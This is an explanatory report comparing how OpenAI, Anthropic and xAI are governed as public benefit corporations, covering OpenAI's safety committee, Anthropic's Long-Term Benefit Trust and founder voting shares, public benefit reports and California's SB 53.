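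On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, meeting the requirement for a second separate director seven weeks early. Christiano researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. He led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's centre for testing AI models. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

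Christiano would be an unusual choice if OpenAI only wanted to satisfy a clause. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He and Kolter are two of the eleven members of the Foundation's full board and, if the committee has otherwise kept the four members it had in November 2025, two of the committee's five.

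Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. So far, the committee has shown outsiders very little that they can verify.

### Who does the checking

The committee's members are part-time directors, while OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, by Kolter's count. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anybody to oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those with publicly known roles work on grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk v. Altman that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation's home page presents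 programmes in disease research, AI resilience and civil society, but none in oversight.

The Foundation could easily remedy this, because the agreements require the company to supply, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable, so a committee that wanted twenty full-time analysts could probably have them. The committee may already borrow company employees without the public knowing, since the contract for these services is also private. But employees who expect to return to their old jobs would be poor inspectors of their own managers.

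### The critics' grades and the replies

The 2026 update of Not For Private Gain carries the names of staff from LASST and the advocacy group Encode AI. It checked 20 commitments shortly before Christiano's appointment. It rated five as met and eight as "presumed" met, mainly because there was no public sign of a breach. It called three potentially unmet: the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation and the independent majority on the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since resolved one of them.

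The eight presumptions may be the most revealing part of that list, because the public doesn't know how often the attorneys general meet OpenAI, whether the directors have had their training or what the committee's contract contains. The doubt about the mission-only rule rests on incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion. These are weaker evidence, because bad results could come from directors who weighed profit against safety, or from directors who cared only about the mission but judged badly or didn't hear about the problem in time.

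The *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the first anniversary of the agreements, is harsher. EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly published it, since the card refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its publisher's own and links to documents on the same file host as the coalition's letters. The Economic Security Project describes EyesOnOpenAI as more than 60 California civic groups that want an independent charity to hold OpenAI's nonprofit assets. On control, the card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". It also objects that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams in about two years.

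One of its charges overstates the agreements, which require the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably asks for but do not directly require the Foundation to staff its safety committee. The Foundation could therefore ask for little without breaking any explicit term on staffing, although its directors could still be failing in their duty to the mission.

OpenAI generally replies that the nonprofit is in charge. Taylor said so on the day of the restructuring, adding that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources". When it appointed Christiano, the Foundation credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI has also said the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

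The attorneys general defended the bargain when they made it. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) presents the concessions as a guarantee that charitable assets would serve their purpose and that safety would come first. Jennings called the negotiation long and intensive, and promised that both offices would hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. Bonta's office has since kept that promise to some extent. In response to a public records request, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), and the Report Card lists an inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion.

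### What a public listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering. In *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, O'Brien (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion and quoted OpenAI's warning that a listing "may be a while". Going public would not by itself end any of the Foundation's powers. The Class N stock would still carry the right to appoint every director, and Bracy points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and keep that right.

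Selling shares would, however, weaken the Foundation's control. If it kept only 5% of the votes, the holders of about 70% of the other shares could remove a director against its wishes; today that would take about 90%. They could still remove at most a third of the board each year, and the Foundation would still choose the successors, but directors might become more reluctant to anger investors.

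A stock market listing would also make it easier to sue over the balancing duty, because the $2 million threshold would then apply. On safety and security issues, the mission-only rule should defeat a complaint that the board gave up too much profit, so OpenAI's directors are better protected on those issues than directors of an ordinary PBC.

OpenAI would probably qualify as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, as SpaceX does, because one holder appoints its whole board. It could not use all the exemptions that come with that status, because its agreement with California requires a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominations committees.

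If OpenAI's shares were publicly traded, the pressure that defeated the board in 2023 would become more visible and more constant. Employees could sell their shares on any trading day, and halting a release would affect the share price within minutes. A 10% fall would also cut the value of the equity the Foundation held at the end of 2025 by about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave in grants that year. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about the warrant, which rewards the Foundation only if OpenAI grows quickly enough.

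EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses these risks in full. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive the offering. Some of this information could become public without a special order, because OpenAI would have to file its charter and material contracts to go public. These would probably include the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

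## Anthropic's trust and its founders' voting share

OpenAI gave its nonprofit parent lasting powers under pressure from two attorneys general. Anthropic faced no such pressure in 2023, when it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the company's directors. In October 2026, a few weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic set out a second arrangement that gives its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on nearly everything else.

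### Why Anthropic added a trust

A PBC's directors may favour the public purpose, but stockholders normally elect them. The lawyers who designed the trust started from this problem. Their article, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), describes the PBC form as the company's first step and the trust as its main innovation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly explains that the company wanted its directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit and purpose when a decision would have effects far beyond the company.

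The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim, whereas most trusts hold property for named people, such as the children of a family. Its aim is the same as the company's public benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Like the directors, the trustees must use their powers so that the company combines making money with its mission.

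The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T stock, which gives it the right to elect directors but pays no dividends and carries no vote on ordinary stockholder business. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that right was to grow from one of the board's five seats to two and then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions that could materially affect the business or its organization.

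Anthropic's trust has no named beneficiaries. The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, take the trustees to court if they neglect their job. As with the balancing duty, the people the trust is meant to benefit cannot sue.

### Three years to a majority, and 38 days with one

The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, about a year after Anthropic created the Class T stock. An undated organisation chart by Pasricha, in *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, shows the trust holding one of five seats, with a majority due at an unspecified future date. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in Donald Trump's White House, joined in February 2026. Vas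 Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026.

By then the board had seven seats. The fullest account of who filled them before the listing is *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. That left four seats for the trust. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say that the trust had elected him, so loops inferred this by elimination.

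The trust's delay in gaining a board majority was partly by design, since it did not have the right to one at the start. The majority lasted only 38 days, from Narasimhan's appointment until Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. The trust had still not replaced him in late October.

Under the charter in force in early October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke tied board votes unless he had a conflict of interest. One of the trust's seats was vacant, so the board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. If the two groups had disagreed, Amodei's casting vote could have defeated the trust's directors. Nobody has reported such a split. Only the trustees could fill the seat, and they left it vacant for five months.

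The trust itself has also changed a good deal. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was another of the five and left in 2024 to work for the US government. The trustees whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists alongside Shah are:

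- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October.

Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic says its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three of these areas well, but unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety.

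### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in the company's profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
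| F | The Founder LLC, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Class F share does not have a fixed number of votes. Its votes always equal 50.1% of the total, so the number rises whenever the company issues more Class A stock. If *A* is the number of Class A votes and *F* the number that the founders' share casts, then:

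$$\frac{F}{F + A} = 0.501 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = \frac{0.501}{0.499}\,A \approx 1.004\,A$$

The founders' Class F share has about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that Class A stockholders have. While that share exists, Class A can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote, however much of the company the public owns. Anthropic's co-founders could therefore keep their majority after selling nearly all their stock, whereas Musk would lose his at SpaceX if he sold enough of his shares.

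They own much less of the company than they control. Each had about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed, and the offering valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares:

$$\frac{7 \times 240 \text{ million}}{18 \text{ billion}} \approx 9.3\%$$

Because Class N shares do not vote, the co-founders' portion of Class A is somewhat larger than that. Together with the Class F share, these votes give them roughly 55% of the general vote if they all vote the same way. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would cut their combined stake to about 2% of the company but would not change the 50.1%. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling share.

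In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders, and that its leaders had never had extra votes before. The listing also ended the right of investors who held preferred stock to elect one director. The Class F share now carries enough votes to elect that director and the two others whom the trust does not choose.

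*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% should not be added to the trust's majority, because they apply to different votes. The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three and decide matters put to stockholders as a whole, such as a merger or a proposal from a pension fund. A change to the charter needs approval from both the board and the stockholders, so to give up PBC status, as xAI did, Anthropic's founders would normally need at least one of the trust's directors to side with their own three.

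Founder control of this kind is common among technology companies, whether or not they are benefit corporations. Lichtenberg, citing Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all new listings, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Delaware's PBC law did not create the Class F share, and an ordinary corporation could have issued an identical one.

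### What outside investors can still do

Investors bought Anthropic's Class A stock despite the company's warning that Class A stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The buyers included two of its suppliers, Google, which invested about $10 billion, and the chip company Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock on 20 November.

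Google and Broadcom have influence over Anthropic that doesn't depend on votes. Before the listing, Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that was still available afterwards. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A board that wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider how to pay those bills, whatever the people who elected it thought. OpenAI's investors had no votes on its board in 2023 either, but their pressure helped to bring Sam Altman back.

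Ordinary stockholders could also sell, and a falling share price would cost employees and founders money. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times article published in the Irish Times, expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. The voting arrangements make that easier, because impatient investors can't replace the company's leaders.

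Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund, which can support nonprofits or the company's mission in other ways. The stake, about 5% of the company, gives the fund's managers no votes. If the fund sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A stock, and the founders' share gains votes to match.

### When the founders disagree or leave

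The Founder LLC votes its one share as a block, and a majority of the continuing co-founders must agree on how to vote it. With all seven still members, a majority is four. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlocked on a merger that Class A stockholders opposed 60 to 40, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 against it, and the merger would fail by that margin.

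So public shareholders decide general matters only when the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. This gives the founders some reason to settle their differences privately, though a faction that expected public shareholders to agree with it might block a majority on purpose.

The founders' voting share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full weight, regardless of how many founders remain. If three remained, two of them would form a majority and could control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote.

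After the lapse, Class A stockholders would elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, while the trust would still choose the majority. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. If the three seats were spread evenly across the groups, new stockholders could fill only about one a year.

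Mowshowitz concludes from this that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they stay, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left. The second conclusion depends on the trust keeping its own share, which has no expiry date but could be changed.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has called the trust an experiment. In 2023 it described a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats, because the company would by then have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

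Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who obtained copies of Anthropic's charter, based his criticism on this clause. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. The size of the threshold matters because if Amazon, Google and a few funds could reach it together, the trustees would keep their powers only as long as those investors allowed it.

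The charter was stronger than Loops had feared in one respect. He found no provision in the September 2026 version that lets other stockholders override the trust. It allows the Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. Loops therefore supposes that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A separate voting agreement was not public either. The trust appears to be a party to it, and it could bind the trustees to choose directors in certain ways.

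Those two documents show what size of majority can change the trust, which shares count towards that majority, and whether the trustees have promised anyone whom they will elect, all of which determine how independent the trust is. On 22 October, four days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and its rules undisclosed.

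It is unclear whether the stockholder failsafe survived the listing. If it did, and if it counts general votes, the Class F share has changed what it means. No coalition of investors could reach even half without the founders. The founders, for their part, would need only some of the public. For a threshold of two-thirds:

$$\frac{66.7\% - 50.1\%}{49.9\%} \approx 33\%$$

The founders would need a third of the Class A votes to use the failsafe, and they own part of Class A themselves. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of those votes. Under those assumptions, the failsafe would become a tool for the founders instead of one for investors to use against the trust.

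### The fourth seat

The listing brought a clearer limit on the trust. It applies to one of the trust's four seats, held by the "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, if the trust picks somebody for that seat, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse. The company's employees, who hold Class E shares for such purposes, then vote on the decision.

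The trust fills three of the board's seven seats without interference and the founders fill three, so whoever prevails on the designated director has the majority. The nominating committee is not neutral, either. Anthropic is a controlled company, like SpaceX, and KSL reports that it has used the exemption from having an independent nominating committee to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

This is what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. That is a fair description, but according to 凤凰网 the committee can only block the trust's candidate, not install its own. The trust could propose someone else, and employees might side with the trustees. The power over removal may matter more. A designated director who had come to share the founders' view could stay in place against the trust's wishes as long as the staff supported him.

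OpenAI's staff had no formal say in November 2023, and their threat to leave reversed the board's decision within days. Anthropic gives its staff a vote, which is more orderly than a threat to quit. But employees often own stock and work for the executives whose conduct may be in dispute. They would probably be a stronger check on rash trustees than on founders who cut corners, although employees who came to distrust their leaders on safety could also vote against them.

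### Can the trust block a decision?

Readers of Anthropic's documents disagree about how much power the trust has beyond electing directors. Bilanz's article describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Popular AI reads the prospectus as giving the trust and its trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so that they can only choose directors and give advice.

What loops found in the charter makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. The company must tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trust can't veto these steps, but the notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected and to replace them if they won't listen. The trust can therefore stop a decision only through its directors, and a dispute over a designated director could take longer than the decision.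 The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, because it can halt a release without replacing any directors.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold seats that belong to the trust. This is some evidence that the trust's choices reach the committee where safety questions arise, even though the trustees do not vote there.

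Anthropic presents the trust as a long-term influence on the company. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The prospectus defends the Class F share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". These two claims are in slight tension. If the founders are the best guardians of the mission, the trust is there to protect it after they leave, but if they might go wrong, the trust should be able to check them while they are still there.

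There is a respectable argument for the limits on the trust, because five people who choose their own successors, own no part of the company and answer to no voters could also make serious mistakes. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks that independent guardians of this kind tend to backfire. An employee vote and a failsafe are reasonable answers to that worry, but they also weaken the trust in the disputes for which Anthropic says it exists, when caution would be expensive and most people at the company would lose by it.

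According to KSL, even if someone who didn't care about the mission gained control of the Class T share, the charter would still require directors to follow its provisions on the public benefit purpose. This would leave the company with the balancing duty, which requires little of directors.

Mowshowitz finds that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its appointments fit that description. The trustees have chosen experienced executives from software, entertainment, finance and medicine, who know how to run a large company and could recognise a badly run one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. Directors with that background may handle such pressure well, but it is harder to tell whether they would recognise a dangerous model from the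 evidence its developers showed them.

On the day of the listing, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who gets to say no when the company's mission and commercial interests conflict. The trust is not publicly known to have changed any company decision, for example by causing a model to be delayed, a contract refused or a director dismissed. The trustees may have changed decisions privately, through the advance notices or by speaking to a director, so the lack of public evidence does not show whether the trust is an effective check or an unused one.

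## The reports on public benefit that each company did or did not publish

The benefit report is the only regular disclosure that benefit corporation law requires. Anthropic published one in 2026. OpenAI's first public report was due around the end of October 2026, and xAI is not known to have published any.

Anthropic must report to its stockholders every two years but may keep the report private. OpenAI has the same obligation, and the restructuring agreements also require it to publish a yearly report on its mission. xAI had to publish a report every year while it was a Nevada benefit corporation.

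OpenAI's agreements require it to issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public. Delaware's statute requires less, although Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, wrote that a PBC must issue such a report. Ebrahim's more important point is that the board decides how to weigh the different interests and what to report about them.

### Anthropic's five pillars

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is open to anyone, and the company promises a new edition every year. Delaware requires neither. About twelve pages of it assess progress toward five goals, which the company calls pillars. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, the web page that introduces the document, describes what success would mean for each:

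- **AI safety research:** people can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.
- **Safety practice and law:** developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulation enforces.
- **Democracy and stability:** democracies hold the lead in AI and use it to serve the public better and promote peace.
- **Prosperity:** AI brings unprecedented growth that lets every person pursue a good life.
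- **Shared benefits:** the benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities.

The pillars on safety research and on law get three pages each, and the others get two.

The pillars serve as the objectives that Delaware requires in a benefit report, but they describe the state of the whole world, and no single company could bring most of them about. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that the company controls some outcomes directly and will achieve others only with partners and governments. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic has failed. Under the second pillar, for example, Anthropic could claim some of the credit if legislators passed a good AI law, and could fairly answer that it doesn't make the laws if they passed nothing.

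Most of the pillars also fit the company's commercial interests. Anthropic is American, so it can count any increase in its lead over Chinese competitors toward the democratic lead in AI as well as toward its own sales. It can count wider use of Claude toward prosperity and shared benefits. Public benefit and profit are most likely to conflict in safety research, because avoiding a severe harm may mean holding back a finished model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". A benefit report is the natural place for a company to record what it gave up, and such a record would be better evidence that the duty to balance profit and public benefit is working than any number of good uses of the product.

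### The examples Anthropic chose

In the foreword, Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress on faith, and she gives examples. The Africa office of the World Health Organization used Claude during an outbreak of a rare strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The office now produces its situation report in under an hour, down from up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee, an aid group, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

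These claims are more useful than a statement of values because they are specific and the organisations they name could contradict them. They mostly measure activity, though. The count of software flaws shows how many were discovered, not how many the software's maintainers have repaired. Claude also designed protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target in the body, but Amodei calls this an early step in drug design. The dashboards in Burkina Faso showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762, under 30%, had given birth with a health worker present. The team is still looking into why. The clinics have benefited from learning about this gap in care, but nobody has closed it yet.

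It is harder to tell how much of this has to do with Anthropic being a benefit corporation. The Ebola team could probably have saved the same hours with another company's model, and an ordinary corporation that sold a good model could publish a similar list of grateful users.

Amodei also draws on Anthropic's survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. The balancing duty covers everyone materially affected by the company's conduct, but a survey of users misses people who never chose the product, such as a translator who has lost clients to it. Anthropic has other ways to hear from them, including dozens of in-person focus groups, which it describes in a public appeal for people's hardest questions about AI. In that appeal it also promises to track and publicly report the specific actions it takes in response.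 If it lists the questions next to the actions, readers can see which questions it did not act on.

### Mission and business in the same accounts

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) acknowledges that public benefit and commercial value are hard to separate. Most of the company's work on its mission happens inside the business: research on safety and how models work internally, applied biomedical research, and discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions. The company writes that these activities have both public benefit and for-profit value. A discount for a charity is partly a gift and partly a way to win a customer, and Delaware law lets the board decide how much of it to report as public benefit.

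The Public Benefit Fund should be easier to measure, because its money can go to people who are not buying anything. The board may, but need not, add 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund's initial 5% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups, and help for workers displaced by AI, a problem to which it had already committed $200 million.

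The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. American charities must make their yearly tax returns public, and reporters learned from the OpenAI Foundation's return what it owned and gave away in 2025. A company-owned fund has no such return to publish, so the benefit report could become the main public account of what the fund does with its stock and whether it keeps its promise not to use that stock for lobbying or political giving.

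### Who checks Anthropic's account

Anthropic assesses its own performance in its public benefit report, as Delaware law allows. It also includes a closing commentary of about two pages from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the statute doesn't require one. The trustees are well placed to write it, since they have no financial stake in the company and receive advance notice of some major steps. Anthropic describes their oversight of its progress on the mission as impartial. But the trustees choose a majority of the board, so they are partly judging their own appointees' work, and they do so in the company's own publication. Their commentary therefore deserves less weight than an outside audit.

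Federal regulators can look beyond what a company reports about itself. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with legal demands for documents on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The commission's powers come from consumer protection law and would be the same if both companies were ordinary corporations.

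Anthropic's listing also gives investors some means of checking the report. Stockholders can sue a listed company that misleads them on something that matters to the share price, and that probably includes statements in a benefit report. A suit over a false number would be more likely to succeed than one over a goal such as human flourishing, so the company has reason to publish accurate figures but also to publish fewer of them.

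Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so under the two-year rule it should have given its stockholders at least two reports before 2026. The page that introduces the 2026 edition does not mention earlier ones. Any that exist probably went to stockholders privately, which was lawful. Anthropic had therefore been a PBC for about five years before the public got a report, and by then it was large enough to be moving toward a stock market listing. The purpose in its charter had also changed by then, so any early reports may have measured progress toward a different aim.

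### OpenAI's first mission report

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Counting a year from then, its first public report on the mission was due around 28 October 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain expected it soon. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published it since. The Report Card, which came out around the anniversary, judges the Foundation's control using board appointments, trial documents and press reports. It cites no mission report on that subject, though its publisher would have had good reason to use one, which is weak evidence that none had appeared by then. Delaware also requires a separate report to stockholders, which isn't due until October 2027.

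The mission that OpenAI must report on is shorter than it used to be. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit's tax form for 2024, released in November 2025, omits the word "safely", which earlier filings had included. Ebrahim was the first to notice. The stated aim is still for artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity. The old wording would have made it more obvious if a truthful report on benefits left out the risks, though OpenAI could argue that "safely" was redundant because a dangerous system would not benefit humanity.

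Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the report. These are the campaign's requests, not terms of the agreements, and half of them concern the Safety and Security Committee. One topic is which decisions count as matters of "safety and security", which OpenAI could settle by publishing the relevant lines of its contract. The campaign also asks when the committee has delayed a model or required safeguards, whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, how the company kept it informed of safety incidents, and what money, staff and access to technology it has. It wants figures for these resources so that people can compare them from year to year. OpenAI might have good reasons to keep some details of a security incident private, but the date of a delayed release or the size of the committee's staff would reveal little.

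The campaign also wants to know how directors who sit on both boards have handled actual conflicts between their duties, whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, and which directors OpenAI considers independent and by what standard. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" according to the Report Card. Sam Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in the energy company Helion, which has been in talks to sell OpenAI power. The boards may have a good explanation of how they deal with both interests, and an annual report would be an obvious place to publish it.

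The other topics are whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing, and the status of a promise known as "stop and assist". In its Charter, a statement of principles that the restructuring agreements oblige the company to adopt, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI still holds to this promise and how it has prepared to keep it. An honest answer would be awkward, because few people would believe the promise if OpenAI had no plan for keeping it, and a detailed plan would show investors when the company intends to leave the race they are funding.

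The campaign's eight topics cover who makes decisions at OpenAI and how, while Anthropic's pillars cover what the world should look like. OpenAI could publish a favorable account of ChatGPT in hospitals and schools as progress toward its mission without answering any of the campaign's questions. The same questions would also suit Anthropic. Readers would learn more about its trust from a list of the notices the trust received and the objections it raised than from another success story about Claude.

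One advantage of OpenAI's report is that the company agreed with two attorneys general to publish it. If OpenAI never publishes it, or publishes a report without substance, California can go to court without waiting for a stockholder to act.

### xAI and Nevada's stricter rule

On paper, xAI had the most demanding reporting duty of the three, but it was a benefit corporation so briefly that at most one report can have come due. If xAI used the calendar year, the deadline was 29 April 2024, at most a few weeks before it gave up the status. If its fiscal year ended in late January or February, the deadline would have fallen in late May or June, and xAI may have given up the status before any report was due.

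xAI is not known to have been penalized over its reporting. Nevada's benefit corporation chapter sets no automatic fine, so someone would have had to bring a benefit enforcement proceeding over a missing report. Investors who first bought shares in xAI's $6 billion round of May 2024 probably could not have sued over a report due in April, because they did not own shares at the deadline. The Future of Life Institute cites the reporting rule in its account of xAI's exit from benefit corporation status but mentions no enforcement.

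xAI was subject to the strictest reporting law but is not known to have published any report. Anthropic published more than it had to, although the law that applied to it was the loosest. It had reasons to publish, including a coming sale of shares to investors who would want to know what its purpose meant.

| Company | Duty | Date | Content | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Report to stockholders at least every two years (Delaware) | First known public report in 2026; yearly from then on, by its own promise | Five pillars, the company's own assessment and a commentary from its trust | None required |
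| OpenAI | The same, plus a yearly public report (restructuring agreements) | First public report due around 28 October 2026; unclear whether it has appeared | Progress toward the mission | Attorneys general; California can go to court |
| xAI | Yearly report on its website (Nevada), until May 2024 | At most one came due, on 29 April 2024 if it used the calendar year | Impact measured against a third-party standard; no report known | No audit; directors and large shareholders could sue |

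## Safety frameworks and model reports

No benefit corporation law requires an AI developer to disclose how dangerous a model must be before the company withholds it. Developers that disclose this do so in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. They report the test results for each model in a system card. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. xAI released its first draft in February 2025, nine months after it gave up benefit corporation status.

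### A California law that ignores corporate form

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers according to their size, so its rules are the same for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

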